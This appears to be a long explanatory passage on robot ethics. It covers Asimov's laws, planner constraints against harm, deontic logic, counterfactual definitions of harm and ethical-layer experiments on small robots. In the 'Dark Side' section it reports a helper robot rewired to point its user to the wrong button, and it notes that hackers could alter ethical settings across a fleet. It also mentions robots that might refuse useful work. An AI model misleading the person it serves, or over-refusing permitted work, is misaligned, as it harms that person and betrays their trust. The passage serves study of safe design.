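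A robot that followed the same rule at home would be oppressive. If a frail man wanted to walk to the shop on an icy morning, the inaction clause would require his robot to stop him, even if he ordered it to stand aside, because obedience ranks lower. Tom Sorell argued on Robohub in 2017 that Asimov's laws suit a care robot whose main goal is to keep an elderly person safe, but that people also need the freedom to risk harming themselves.

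In the story, the base obtains a few robots whose First Law lacks the inaction clause. The rescues stop, but one of these robots could now kill someone in two permitted steps. It could release a heavy weight above a person, which counts as harmless because the robot knows it is quick enough to catch the weight. It could then let the weight fall, because gravity would be doing the damage and the law no longer forbids inaction.

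The loophole depends on checking each action separately. A designer could close it without restoring the full duty to rescue by forbidding any sequence in which something the robot set in motion injures a person. The robot would then have to catch a weight it had dropped, but it would not have to rescue the technicians.

### When every option harms someone

In Asimov's first robot story, "Robbie", a robot snatches a little girl from the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. Nearly everyone would approve, but the First Law, read literally, forbids both grabbing her, which injures her, and leaving her, which lets her come to harm. No law ranks above the First to resolve the conflict.

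Scoring each violation as yes or no makes the problem worse, because both options would score 1 on harm and the lower laws would have to break the tie. With no orders to follow, the robot would choose the option that best protected itself, which might well mean keeping away from the tractor. To choose correctly, the robot has to measure how bad each harm is, and the laws give no way to do that.

Even a good measure of harm cannot decide between two people in equal danger when the robot can reach only one. The robot then applies the Second Law and goes to whoever shouts an order or, if that does not settle it, applies the Third and goes to whoever is safer to reach. If the options tie on all three laws, the ranking gives no answer. Asimov's later robots choose unpredictably in such cases and stick to their choice. Clarke similarly recommends that real machines detect the deadlock, then either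 pick an option arbitrarily or make a small move and reassess. This saves one person instead of none, but it does not justify choosing that person over the other.

In some of the stories, robots choose the action that harms the fewest people. In one from 1974, a character explains that robots "go by numbers" because judging people's worth more finely would take so long that the robot could not act. Counting gives an answer whenever the numbers differ, but it turns the First Law into what Nozick called a utilitarianism of rights. A robot sheriff that followed this rule would punish an innocent man to prevent a riot that would harm more people.

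### Humanity above the individual

Counting also makes it possible to treat humanity as a whole as the thing to protect. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines that manage the world's economy make deliberate errors for humanity's good. They may harm an individual, but only minimally and only to save a greater number. Asimov made the idea a separate rule, the Zeroth Law, in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), where two robots work it out for themselves. It forbids a robot to injure humanity or, through inaction, to allow humanity to come to harm. The First Law then applies only where it does not conflict with the Zeroth Law.

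In the scoring scheme, the Zeroth Law adds a fourth score, H(a), for harm to humanity, which the robot compares first. Harm to an individual then matters only between options that are exactly equal for humanity. If a robot estimates that killing a politician would make a catastrophe very slightly less likely, the strict order requires it to kill. Although the top rule is worded as a prohibition, it works as an open-ended goal, so the robot would behave much like a goal-based one.

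It is also difficult to estimate what would injure humanity. A human character in the novel objects that one can point to an injured person but not to injured humanity. The robot Giskard acts on the new law, and his uncertainty about whether he has chosen rightly destroys his brain. In a later novel, his companion Daneel admits that in practice the robots could never decide what would injure humanity. Clarke notes that the law also has political consequences. The robots judge themselves better qualified than anyone else to look after the species, and they come to think that they should shape people as well as protect them.

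### Harm the robot does not know about

These scores are the robot's own predictions. HRI Podcast's *The Laws Of Robotics* (2021) discusses a murder method from Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun*. One robot puts a substance on an arrow without knowing that it is poison, and a second robot hands the arrow to a boy without knowing what is on it. Neither robot predicts harm, so both actions score zero. A character in the novel complains that the First Law forbids only what the robot knows to be harmful, and that roboticists have misled the public by leaving out that qualification.

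Both robots apply the law correctly to what they know, so better reasoning about rules would not help here. In a more ordinary example from Clarke, a robot with no first-aid training moves an accident victim and breaks the person's spine. That robot needed knowledge of injuries, which no ranking of rules can provide.

### What the critics propose instead

Clarke also tried to write down the further rules that Asimov's robots must be following for the stories to make sense. One requires a robot to perform the duties its makers programmed it to perform. Others forbid it to act unless its actions are subject to the laws, or to help build any robot that is not subject to them. Robots that supervise other robots need still more rules. The longer list loses the simplicity that made the original attractive, and Clarke warned that a real attempt would probably end in "fuzzy generalities" that no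 one could program.

He concluded that the stories together disprove Asimov's original idea, and that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. The stories cannot support that broad conclusion. They show that one set of rules fails in situations Asimov designed to make it fail, but they do not show how often such situations arise or whether a narrower set would do better.

His practical advice does not depend on it. He suggested that engineers use the content of the laws as guidelines from a system's first design through its maintenance, audit whether the controls work, settle in advance who is legally responsible for harm, and leave poorly structured decisions to people. "Little Lost Robot" illustrates the need for audits. A robot with the shortened First Law hides among 62 normal ones after an irritated physicist tells it to lose itself. Asimov's robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, interviews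 all 63 and cannot tell which one it is. An inspector who could only question the robots would do no better, which is a reason to put at least some constraints where people can examine them.

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, in *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, objected to the laws on moral grounds. If a robot is like Andrew in Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man", who seems to enjoy his work and to want freedom, it probably has moral standing, and laws that make it a slave are wrong. If it has no moral standing, the laws are still unsatisfactory, for a reason Anderson took from Kant. Kant thought that animals had no rights but that people should treat them kindly, because someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards humans. Anderson applied this to the people who bully Andrew and then insult the man who rescues him. The argument is stronger for robots that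 closely resemble people.

The second half of the argument depends on a claim about human psychology, and a scene in a story is weak evidence for it. Anderson also blames the robot's rules for what the bullies do, although a law against vandalising robots would protect Andrew without changing his programming. In a note to the 2007 journal version of her paper, she partly conceded the point by accepting that the Three Laws strictly give humans no permissions. She thought people would naturally read the laws as permissive unless some other principle contradicted that reading.

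In a later chapter, *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (2011), she argued again that Asimov had rejected the laws in "The Bicentennial Man". That is a fair reading of the story, but Asimov probably had not rejected them. In 1981, five years after the story appeared, he wrote that the Three Laws were the only way for rational human beings to deal with robots, "or with anything else".

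Anderson wanted to replace the fixed ranking with several prima facie duties, any of which can outweigh another depending on the case. She acknowledged that such a list does not determine which duty wins, and proposed that a machine learn this by generalising from ethicists' judgements about particular cases. She wanted to start with programs that only advise people, the first of them for health-care workers. An adviser can ask a human for missing facts and leave them to decide dilemmas on which the experts disagree, whereas a robot acting alone would have to freeze or choose arbitrarily. The medicine-reminder robot that challenges some refusals and accepts others came out of this work, and Anderson, Anderson and colleagues describe the aim as ethical machines that do not rely on "preloaded hierarchical laws". However, a learned balance is harder to predict than a ranking, and it inherits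 any mistakes in the cases it learned from.

Robin Murphy, a roboticist, and David Woods, who studies how people and machines work together, took a more practical line in 2009. They complained that Asimov made the robot responsible for safety, when in law a robot is a product and the owner or manufacturer is liable. They proposed three replacements:

1. A human may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and robot meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
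2. When dealing with people, a robot must respond as appropriate to each person's role.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can hand over control smoothly and that this is consistent with the other two laws.

For the first of these, they wanted checklists, recorders like an aircraft's black box, and sensible default behaviour when a robot loses its radio link. They thought some researchers preferred asking forgiveness to asking permission. Their example was a Carnegie Mellon University team that set out in 1995 to drive autonomously across America without all the necessary permits and was stopped by the authorities in Kansas.

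The second law covers cases like that of Andrew's bullies. A robot may ignore a hacker, or ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the request. The third law replaces a simple rule of self-preservation with one that also covers the transfer of control between robot and human, a known source of accidents in automated systems. A robot in Speedy's position would report that it was stuck and let Powell take over, if its radio could reach him.

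Some of their case against Asimov is dated. They doubted that robots could follow open-ended conversation, which language models now handle well. Their point about liability still applies, because a robot that understands every word is still somebody's product. The weakness of their laws is that "highest standards" and "as appropriate" leave most of the content to other documents, so a manufacturer would still need something like ISO 13482 to know what to build. Also, only the first law is addressed to people. The others still have "a robot" as their subject, although designers have to provide the abilities they require.

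### A device for plots, and a set of tests

Defenders of Asimov reply that he never offered the laws as an engineering specification. He said they contained "just enough ambiguity" to provide the conflicts he needed for new stories. According to HRI Podcast, he worked out the laws' limitations himself and used them to drive his plots.

This answers the charge of naivety, but it gives no support to people who quote the laws as a ready-made code for robots. It suggests using the stories as tests instead, since each describes a situation precisely enough for a designer to try it on a different set of rules. The designer could test how a machine responds when it gets a casual order that leads into danger, when a stranger tells it to destroy itself, or when a poisoning is divided between it and another machine. Another test is whether it freezes when two people are in equal danger. A system that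 passes may still fail in some way that Asimov never thought of, but designers could find any faults these tests reveal by reading the stories.

The laws are convenient for experiments because they are short, familiar and already ranked. Researchers have built robots to follow them and have given them to AI models as instructions. In both cases, they first had to define "harm" and "inaction" for the machine.

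## Writing "do no harm" in logic for a planner

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current state of the world to a goal. It represents each action only by the conditions the action needs and the facts it changes, so anyone who wants it to avoid harm must describe harm in those terms. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, did this for part of Asimov's First Law. In one of their examples, a software robot, or "softbot", told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody had copied to tape. In another, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy road. Both robots achieve their goals, which don't include preserving the documents or leaving the road clear.

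Weld and Etzioni limited what people could tell the planner about harm to two kinds of constraint, dont-disturb and restore. They had considered giving the planner a measure of value for every state of the world, but it would then have to look for the best plan instead of any plan that works, and in the worst case it would have to examine every plan. Proving each action harmless in a general logic of time would also take too long.

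### Dont-disturb and restore

Let W₀ be the state of the world at the start and Wⱼ the state after the plan's j-th action, with n actions in all. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n,

if W₀ ⊨ C, then Wⱼ ⊨ C.

The symbol ⊨ means that the condition on the right is true in the state on the left. In words, no action may make C false if it was true at the start. For the documents, the constraint is

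dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)),

where ∨ means "or". Each item f must either have a copy on tape or still exist as a file. An uncopied document meets this condition at the start because it exists, and deleting it would make both halves false.

The other constraint, restore(C), applies only to the final state, Wₙ. If G is the goal and ¬ means "not", the plan must satisfy

if W₀ ⊨ C, then Wₙ ⊨ C or G ⊨ ¬C.

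A robot may therefore open a drawer while it works, as long as it closes the drawer before it finishes. The last part is an exception for goals that require C to be false, such as a user's request for an open drawer.

Dont-disturb overrides the user's goal, and the goal overrides restore. The softbot must therefore refuse to free space if the only way is to delete uncopied documents, but it should obey an order even if it has to leave a file uncompressed. Weld and Etzioni thought tidiness, unlike safety, should give way to a direct order. This is a strict priority order like Asimov's, with tidiness in the place of self-preservation. The person writing the list has to decide which conditions deserve the stronger protection, because the logic does not determine this.

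Both constraints protect only what is true at the start. If a user wants other people kept out of all her files, but one file is already open to everyone, the softbot need not close it, though it must not open any more. This limit also stops dont-disturb constraints from contradicting one another. If one constraint protects "the door is open" and another protects "the door is closed", only one condition is true at the start, so together they require the robot to leave the door as it found it. A robot that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint. If constraints instead require conditions to hold whatever the starting state, no procedure can always work out whether a list of them is consistent.

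### The violation test and the four repairs

Before the planner adds an action to a plan, it compares each effect of the action, E, with each protected condition, C. The function violation(E, C) returns "false" if they cannot conflict, "true" if they must, and otherwise a formula for when they do. If C is P ∨ Q and the action makes P false, the function returns ¬Q, because the action violates C only when Q is also false.

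Suppose the softbot considers deleting the document paper.tex. The test returns ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex), which means the deletion breaks the constraint unless there is a copy on tape. The planner then has four possible repairs.

| Repair | What the planner does | Result for paper.tex |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | Accepts the action because its effect was already true at the start | Fails, because the file existed at the start |
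| Confront | Finds the condition that triggers the effect and makes it false before acting | Fails, because the command deletes the file unconditionally |
| Evade | Makes another part of the protected condition true | Works, if the softbot first copies the file to tape |
| Refuse | Leaves the action out and looks for another way to the goal | Works, if there is other space to free |

Disavowing allows the softbot to delete a temporary file that it made itself, because that file did not exist at the start. If moving a tray spills tea only when the cup has no lid, a drink robot can confront the problem by putting a lid on. With evasion, a prohibition can lead a planner to do extra work, as when the softbot makes a backup that nobody asked for so that it may delete the original file.

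Each call to the test is quick, taking time proportional to e × c, where e is the number of facts in the action's effects and c is the number of terms in the constraint. Three effects and four terms need about a dozen comparisons. It is harder to predict how the constraints will affect the whole search. Refusing actions leaves fewer plans to consider, which can speed up the planner, but it can also make the planner search much deeper for a safe plan, or search forever.

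For restore, the planner first finds a safe plan without considering tidiness, then adds clean-up goals and drops any it cannot achieve. It also tests the clean-up actions, since wiping a counter can drop crumbs on the floor. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that this method can leave an avoidable mess. If two actions would both reach the goal but only one does irreversible damage, the planner may choose that one and never reconsider. They had not met this problem in the cases they investigated, and they argued that most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are reversible, though dropping a cup is clearly not.

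### What the planner has to know

The method guarantees safety only under the usual assumptions of classical planning: the planner's description of the starting state is complete and correct, only the planner's actions change the world, and every action has entirely predictable effects. People must also list every fact that each action changes. If the description of a command that deletes a folder does not mention the files inside, the violation test will not detect their loss.

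The pothole example does not fit these assumptions. The oil slick endangers drivers, and drivers change the world too, so the planner could not predict a crash. It could still satisfy a restore constraint that the road be clear of equipment and oil, but only if someone had already recognised the danger and written it as a condition on what the robot leaves behind.

Weld and Etzioni called an agent "vigilant" if it prevents people from harming themselves, as Asimov's inaction clause requires. A computer that asks whether you really want to delete all your files has a simple form of vigilance. They suggested adding a name to each constraint to show whose actions it covers, such as the robot's own, Sam's or everyone's. But they expected several problems:

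- The robot does not know what Sam is trying to do, so it might undo his work or tidy up before he has finished.
- People would probably find the interference extremely annoying.
- A robot with incomplete information might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers that it could prevent.

Extending the constraint to other people's actions also means the robot may be unable to comply. It can satisfy a constraint on its own actions by doing nothing, but doing nothing does not stop Sam from deleting a file. If Sam and someone else endanger two protected things at once, the robot may have no plan that saves both.

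### Obligations in logic

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. It adds an operator, ○, to ordinary logic, so that ○P means "it ought to be the case that P". P is forbidden if ○¬P is true and permitted if ○¬P is false. The standard version has two characteristic principles:

- ○(P → Q) → (○P → ○Q). If it ought to be that P implies Q, and P ought to be the case, then Q ought to be the case.
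- ○P → ¬○¬P. If P ought to be the case, its opposite is not also obligatory.

In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed that robots should perform only actions they can prove permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans. They argued that passing tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour in new cases, whereas a proof covers every case its formulas describe. If the robot cannot settle a question, it waits for people to settle it. They estimated that a robot's rules and background facts would come to at most about four million formulas, which they thought computers could already handle fast enough.

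Standard deontic logic does not specify who must act, so they used a version in which ⊖ₓP means "x ought to see to it that P". In this notation, they wrote the First Law roughly as

∀x ∀y ∀p ((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → ⊖ₓ¬p)).

"Do no harm" can be written as a formula: for every robot x, human y and state of affairs p, if p is injurious to y, then x ought to see to it that p is not the case. The formula doesn't mention who causes p, so it includes the inaction clause of Asimov's First Law and obliges every robot to prevent every injury. It also doesn't define "injurious", so someone has to tell the robot which states of affairs the word covers.

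Bringsjord and colleagues tested a simpler set of rules on an imagined intensive care unit. One robot looks after a patient on life support and could switch it off to provide organs for five other people. A second robot looks after a patient in severe pain and could delay an expensive painkiller to save money. For each of four candidate ethical codes, a program tries to prove that the first patient stays on life support and the second gets the painkiller. It succeeds only with the code that forbids both harmful actions. A code that forbids only the delay fails because it places no restrictions on the first robot.

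This is a useful way to find omissions in a code before anyone installs it. However, the proof assumes that the robots fulfil their strict obligations, so engineers need other methods, such as model checking, to find out whether the software obeys the code.

### Duties that follow a broken duty

A robot's rules must still make sense after someone has broken one. Bringsjord and colleagues illustrated why this is difficult with a paradox that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Let s stand for "the surgeon Jones performs a life-saving operation" and t for "Jones tells the patient he will perform it".

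1. ○s: Jones ought to operate.
2. ○(s → t): it ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient.
3. ¬s → ○¬t: if he does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬s: he does not operate.

All four statements could easily be true together. But statement 2 and the first principle of the logic give ○s → ○t, and adding statement 1 gives ○t. Statements 3 and 4 give ○¬t. Jones therefore both ought to tell the patient and ought not to, which contradicts the second principle. In ordinary logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a robot using these formulas could prove that any action was permissible, including switching off the life support.

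A robot that never broke a rule would still face this problem, because the people it works with will sometimes break theirs. Some deontic logics can handle such cases, and Bringsjord and colleagues were trying to adapt and automate them. Dont-disturb constraints avoid the paradox, but only because they cannot express a duty that arises when someone breaks another duty. A home robot needs such duties. For example, it should not knock anyone over, but if it does, it should call for help.

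### Harm as a comparison

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, tried to define harm itself, so that people would not have to list every harmful condition. They started from a common view in philosophy, that an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. Their definition compares the action with a default action, which whoever applies the definition must choose. In a simplified form, the harm done by action a when the outcome is y is

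h(a, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, y) × max{0, U(y\*) − U(y)}.

Here y\* is an outcome that the default action could have produced, P is its probability given what actually happened, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. The sum runs over all values of y\*. Taking the maximum with 0 leaves out cases where the default would have been no better, so benefits to some people do not cancel harms to others.

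A machine can then choose the action with the highest expected value of U − λh, where λ is its aversion to harm. At λ = 0, this is ordinary goal-based ethics. At λ = 49, harm counts fifty times as much as benefit, as in the moderate deontology that D'Alessandro describes. Such a view needs a measure of harm, which the definition supplies.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the 20% who are allergic to it. Either way, 80% survive, so a machine that looks only at survival cannot choose between the treatments. Richens and colleagues assume that a patient's natural recovery, response to treatment 1 and allergy to treatment 2 are independent. Their model then gives these results, with harm as the share of patients who die but would have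 lived under the default:

| Action | Survival | Harm relative to doing nothing | Harm relative to treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 16% |

If doing nothing is the default, treatment 2 harms the 10% of patients (0.2 × 0.5) who are allergic but would have recovered untreated. Doing nothing harms nobody, because harm is measured against it. If treatment 1 is the default, doing nothing harms the 30% of patients (0.5 × 0.6) who would die untreated but whom treatment 1 would cure.

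The natural default depends on the person's duty to the patient. A passer-by who has no such duty and does nothing has failed to help but has done no harm, so the default is doing nothing. If clinical guidelines require a doctor to give treatment 1, the default is treatment 1, and giving nothing can count as harm. The choice of default therefore largely determines when inaction counts as harm, which Asimov's First Law addresses in a separate clause. When someone faints, a robot that only delivers drinks is like the passer-by, while one sold with a fall alarm is more like the doctor. People have to decide what the robot owed its user before the formula can calculate the harm.

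Richens and colleagues also applied their definition to a statistical model of a schizophrenia drug, aripiprazole, built from trial data. A machine that ignored harm would pick 19.3 mg a day, the dose with the greatest expected improvement. A somewhat lower dose reduced the expected improvement by only 2% and the expected harm, measured relative to no drug, by 90%. But the calculation needs a causal model of how the same patient would have responded to another dose, which outcome statistics alone cannot provide.

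### A rival definition

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and choosing it over some alternative caused the worse outcome. The default depends on what people can reasonably expect. A diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

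Beckers and colleagues also use a broader test of causation, which can hold some actual facts fixed when imagining a different action. In their example, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him. Compared with doing nothing, this did not harm Bob, because the collision would have injured him more. But Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the two cars did not collide. Bob would then have been unhurt if his car had not hit the fence, so the car did harm him. The manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified, but not if Bob is right that he could have swerved safely after a warning.

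In a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same three researchers applied their approach to the two treatments, comparing each with every alternative and taking a cure as the default. Treatment 1 then harms the 16% of patients who die but would have lived on treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms the 20% whom it kills, including those who would have died of the disease anyway. Beckers and colleagues object that if doing nothing is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. A robot designed only to avoid harm would then do nothing rather than give treatment 2, although treatment 2 saves 30 more patients in every hundred than doing nothing does.

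Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison and need not be a good action. They also think the rival definition counts too much as harm. In one counterexample, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. The soldier would have died either way, but the rival definition can hold fixed the fact that the other sharpshooter did not fire, and so count the officer as having harmed the soldier. The definition also takes too long to compute in large models, though Beckers and colleagues expect most practical models to be small enough to avoid this problem.

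Richens and colleagues' definition is easier for a robot to use when choosing what to do next, because it needs only one comparison for each action. The broader test is better suited to investigating an accident, when Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which alternatives the car had. Both definitions still require someone to set a default.

A robot that always switches to the less harmful of two treatments may never settle on one, because pairwise comparisons of harm can form a cycle. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes three tuberculosis treatments for which counterfactual comparisons do this: B is less harmful than A, and C is less harmful than B, but C is more harmful than A. Such a cycle can arise when a measure of harm counts the people who would have done better on the other treatment, as the harm rate in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026)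 does. For example, if the treatments rank A, B, C from best to worst for one third of patients, B, C, A for another third and C, A, B for the rest, then two-thirds of patients do better on A than on B, two-thirds do better on B than on C, and two-thirds do better on C than on A.

Sawant and Stensrud would define harm by expected utility instead, without asking what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment. This always gives a consistent ranking. But if only survival matters, it makes treatments 1 and 2 equally harmful, although only treatment 2 kills patients who would have recovered on their own.

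## Robots that predict harm before they act

Weld and Etzioni's planner looks up the effects of each action in a list that people wrote beforehand. A robot can instead simulate the next few seconds to predict what each action would lead to, given where everyone is and how they are moving. An ethical layer is a separate part of a robot's software that does this, then uses rules to reject or rerank the actions. It can respond to situations nobody described in advance, such as someone walking towards a hole from an unexpected side. But the simulation must include the hole and a reasonable guess about where the person is going.

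### How an ethical layer chooses

The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an earlier filter of this kind, the ethical governor, for military robots. It checked each lethal action that the robot's other software proposed and blocked any that broke a stated constraint. In an interview on Robohub, Arkin said his group had also developed a version for health care. A filter that can only veto proposals does not satisfy Asimov's inaction clause. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) points out that protecting someone may require an action that the rest of the software would never propose, so the ethical layer must also generate actions of its own.

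In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) called their system for predicting harm a consequence engine. In their example, a robot and a woman are both heading for a hole, and the robot has four possible actions. It simulates each action and gives the result two danger scores, one for itself and one for the woman. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a slow collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

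| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to woman |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The layer then applies a rule with two branches:

- If the woman is equally safe whatever the robot does, allow the actions that are safe for the robot.
- Otherwise, allow only the actions that are least dangerous for her.

Her scores differ, so the second branch applies and leaves only "ahead right". The robot bumps into her before she reaches the hole. If she were not there, "ahead right" would be safe too, so the first branch would rule out only "straight ahead", and the robot's ordinary software would choose among the other three actions.

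This is a strict priority order, with the woman's safety above the robot's. It also handles the conflict in "Robbie", where Asimov's First Law forbids both grabbing the girl and leaving her in front of the tractor. The danger scores provide a measure of harm, which the law lacks, though engineers had to choose the numbers.

In Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), Winfield described the consequence engine as ruling out actions the robot should not take. He suggested that a designer could have it block any action that ISO 13482 does not allow. In the hole scenario, however, the rule blocks three of the four actions, so in practice it determines what the robot does.

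### One person in danger, then two

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on small wheeled robots called e-pucks in a 2.2 by 1.8 metre arena. One robot had the engine and another stood in for the human. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software, and the stand-in had no information about it.

The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real time, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds of movement. That was enough to predict the next ten seconds for each of about 30 actions. A motion-tracking system supplied everyone's position, so the experiment did not test whether a robot could find people and hazards with its own sensors.

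Because the robot had so many possible actions, Winfield and colleagues scored them by formula. An action scored well if it took the robot towards its destination. When the simulation showed someone in danger, moving towards that person earned a larger bonus.

They ran three trials. When the robot was alone in the arena, it avoided the hole every time. When one stand-in was heading for the hole, the robot left its route, intercepted the stand-in and then continued to its destination, again in every run. These rescues relied on the stand-in's own collision avoidance, which turned it away when the robot came close, whereas a person might step around the robot and keep going.

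In the third trial, two stand-ins headed for the hole from equal distances. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield's own account, gives the results of the 33 runs:

| Stand-ins rescued | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

The robot had enough time to save one of them, but in some runs it set off towards one stand-in, switched to the other and reached neither. Winfield calls this dithering. The engine made a fresh decision every half second, and its rules gave no priority to finishing a rescue it had already begun. The successes came partly from chance, because the robots never started at exactly the same place or moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger slightly earlier and got the robot moving.

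Winfield deliberately left out a rule for choosing which of the two to save, partly because he thought ethicists should write it. But a rule against switching would have made the robot keep to its first choice, as Asimov's later robots do, without specifying whom to save. With such a rule, the robot would probably have saved one of the two in many of the 14 cases where it saved neither.

### Asimov's laws on humanoid robots

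In *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) built a layer that covered all three of Asimov's laws. They used two NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall, and one again stood in for the human. The arena had two marked locations, and the experimenters could designate either as dangerous.

About once a second, the layer worked through three steps:

1. It inferred from the direction of the human's gaze which location she was heading for. It then listed up to five places where the robot could go: the two locations and three points along her path.
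2. It simulated both of them walking in straight lines and assumed they would stop if they came within half a metre of each other.
3. It scored where each would end up.

The score for either of them was

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))),

where d is the distance in metres from the dangerous location. The score is about 0.08 at the location itself, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at half a metre. If nobody had given an order and the human's score was above 0.75, the layer added the robot's score to hers. In all other cases it counted only hers. It overrode the robot's current destination when the best and worst options differed by more than 0.2.

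| Experiment | Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Its initial destination is dangerous; the human stands still | Went to the safe location |
| Obedience | The same, but the human orders it to go there | Went to the dangerous location |
| Human safety | The human walks towards danger | Intercepted her, then went to its own destination |
| Safety and obedience | The same, but she has ordered it to go elsewhere | Intercepted her first, then obeyed |

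Vanderelst and Winfield plotted five trials of each experiment, and the robot followed Asimov's order of priority in all of them. The formula contains no score for obedience, so the layer applied the Second Law indirectly, by ignoring danger to the robot when a human gave it a command. If the human was standing still, every option then scored the same, so the layer did not intervene and the robot continued to the place she had named.

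In a further test with the same software, a second human was added and the two walked towards different dangerous locations. The robot went to the slower walker, who was further from danger, although a sensible rescuer would first stop whoever was closer. The layer added the two people's scores and chose the single action with the best total, so it did not evaluate stopping the faster one first and then going back for the other. In ten more runs with both humans set to the same speed, the robot still headed for whichever happened to be slower.

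Vanderelst and Winfield had not foreseen this, even though they wrote the rules themselves and the arena contained only three robots. Adding up people's scores is also goal-based reasoning. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* (2015), the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper accepts that the robot is ethical in a limited sense, but notes that its design assumes consequences are what matter.

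### Rules that people can read

A single combined score makes it hard to see why a robot chose one action over another. Bremner and colleagues replaced the score with a program that explicitly compares two options, first by how far each leaves the human from danger. If they tie, it compares how close each brings the robot to the place a human has ordered it to go, and then how far each leaves the robot from danger. The program generates rescue plans only when none of the robot's ordinary options keeps the human safe. A recorder, which they call an ethical black box, logs the predictions, the comparisons and the deciding rule so that an investigator can reconstruct each choice.

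They also gave each law a cut-off, which Asimov's laws lack. Two options that both leave the human more than 1.5 metres from danger count as equally safe, so the robot can use the Second Law to choose between them.

The cut-offs can matter as much as the order of the laws. In one experiment with NAO robots, the human walked towards danger and the layer evaluated three points where the robot could intercept her. Two of them kept her far enough from the danger, and the robot picked the earlier one because it was safer for itself. Its predictions of walking times were inaccurate, so it reached her from the side instead of waiting in her path.

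Bremner and colleagues then lowered the cut-offs to one metre and added a tie-breaking rule that favoured a longer wait at the meeting point. Both points now counted as safe enough for the robot as well, so it applied the new rule and chose the later one. This choice made the interception more reliable, because the robot was already standing in her path when she arrived, but it also let her get closer to the danger. Both versions used the same three laws with the same ranking.

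In the three other experiments, which repeated the rest of Vanderelst and Winfield's tests, the robot also did what the rules required. Bremner and colleagues describe one representative trial of each, so the results show that the design can work but not how often it fails.

### Turning the layer against its user

An ethical layer needs to predict what a person will do and what would be bad for them in order to protect them. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) showed that the same predictions can be used to harm that person. In the experiment, a NAO robot standing in for a human had to choose between two buttons on the floor, one that brought a reward and one that brought a penalty. A helper robot had information about which button was correct. It could do nothing, walk to either button or point at either one, and its software was written on the assumption that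 the human would follow its pointing.

Let q_h be the score for the human's predicted result and q_r the score for the robot's. One line of code determined which of them the robot maximised:

- With q = q_h, the robot pointed out the correct button whenever the human headed for the wrong one.
- With q = q_r, it ignored her and went to the correct button itself.
- With q = −q_h, it pointed to the wrong button whenever she was heading for the right one, and otherwise left her alone.

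Vanderelst and Winfield ran each version six times. The human started towards the correct button in three runs and towards the wrong one in the other three. The last version differs from the first by a minus sign. Limits enforced in the motion controller would not stop the last version from pointing at the wrong button, because that movement is physically harmless.

Anyone who can rewrite a robot's code can make it dangerous, with or without an ethical layer, but making it mislead its user effectively takes much more work if it has no model of her. Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* makes a similar point about driverless cars, arguing that explicit ethical rules concentrate control of the vehicle in a few settings, which a hacker could change across a whole fleet.

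Vanderelst and Winfield considered having each robot check its rules against a secure server and shut down if the rules did not match. They doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that preventing misuse is beyond the scope of engineering and requires regulation backed by legislation.

### Proving that a robot follows its rules

The robot's preference for the slower walker became apparent only because someone added a second human. Model checking looks for such unexpected behavior more systematically. A program examines every possible run of a formal model and either proves that a stated property always holds or produces a case where it does not.

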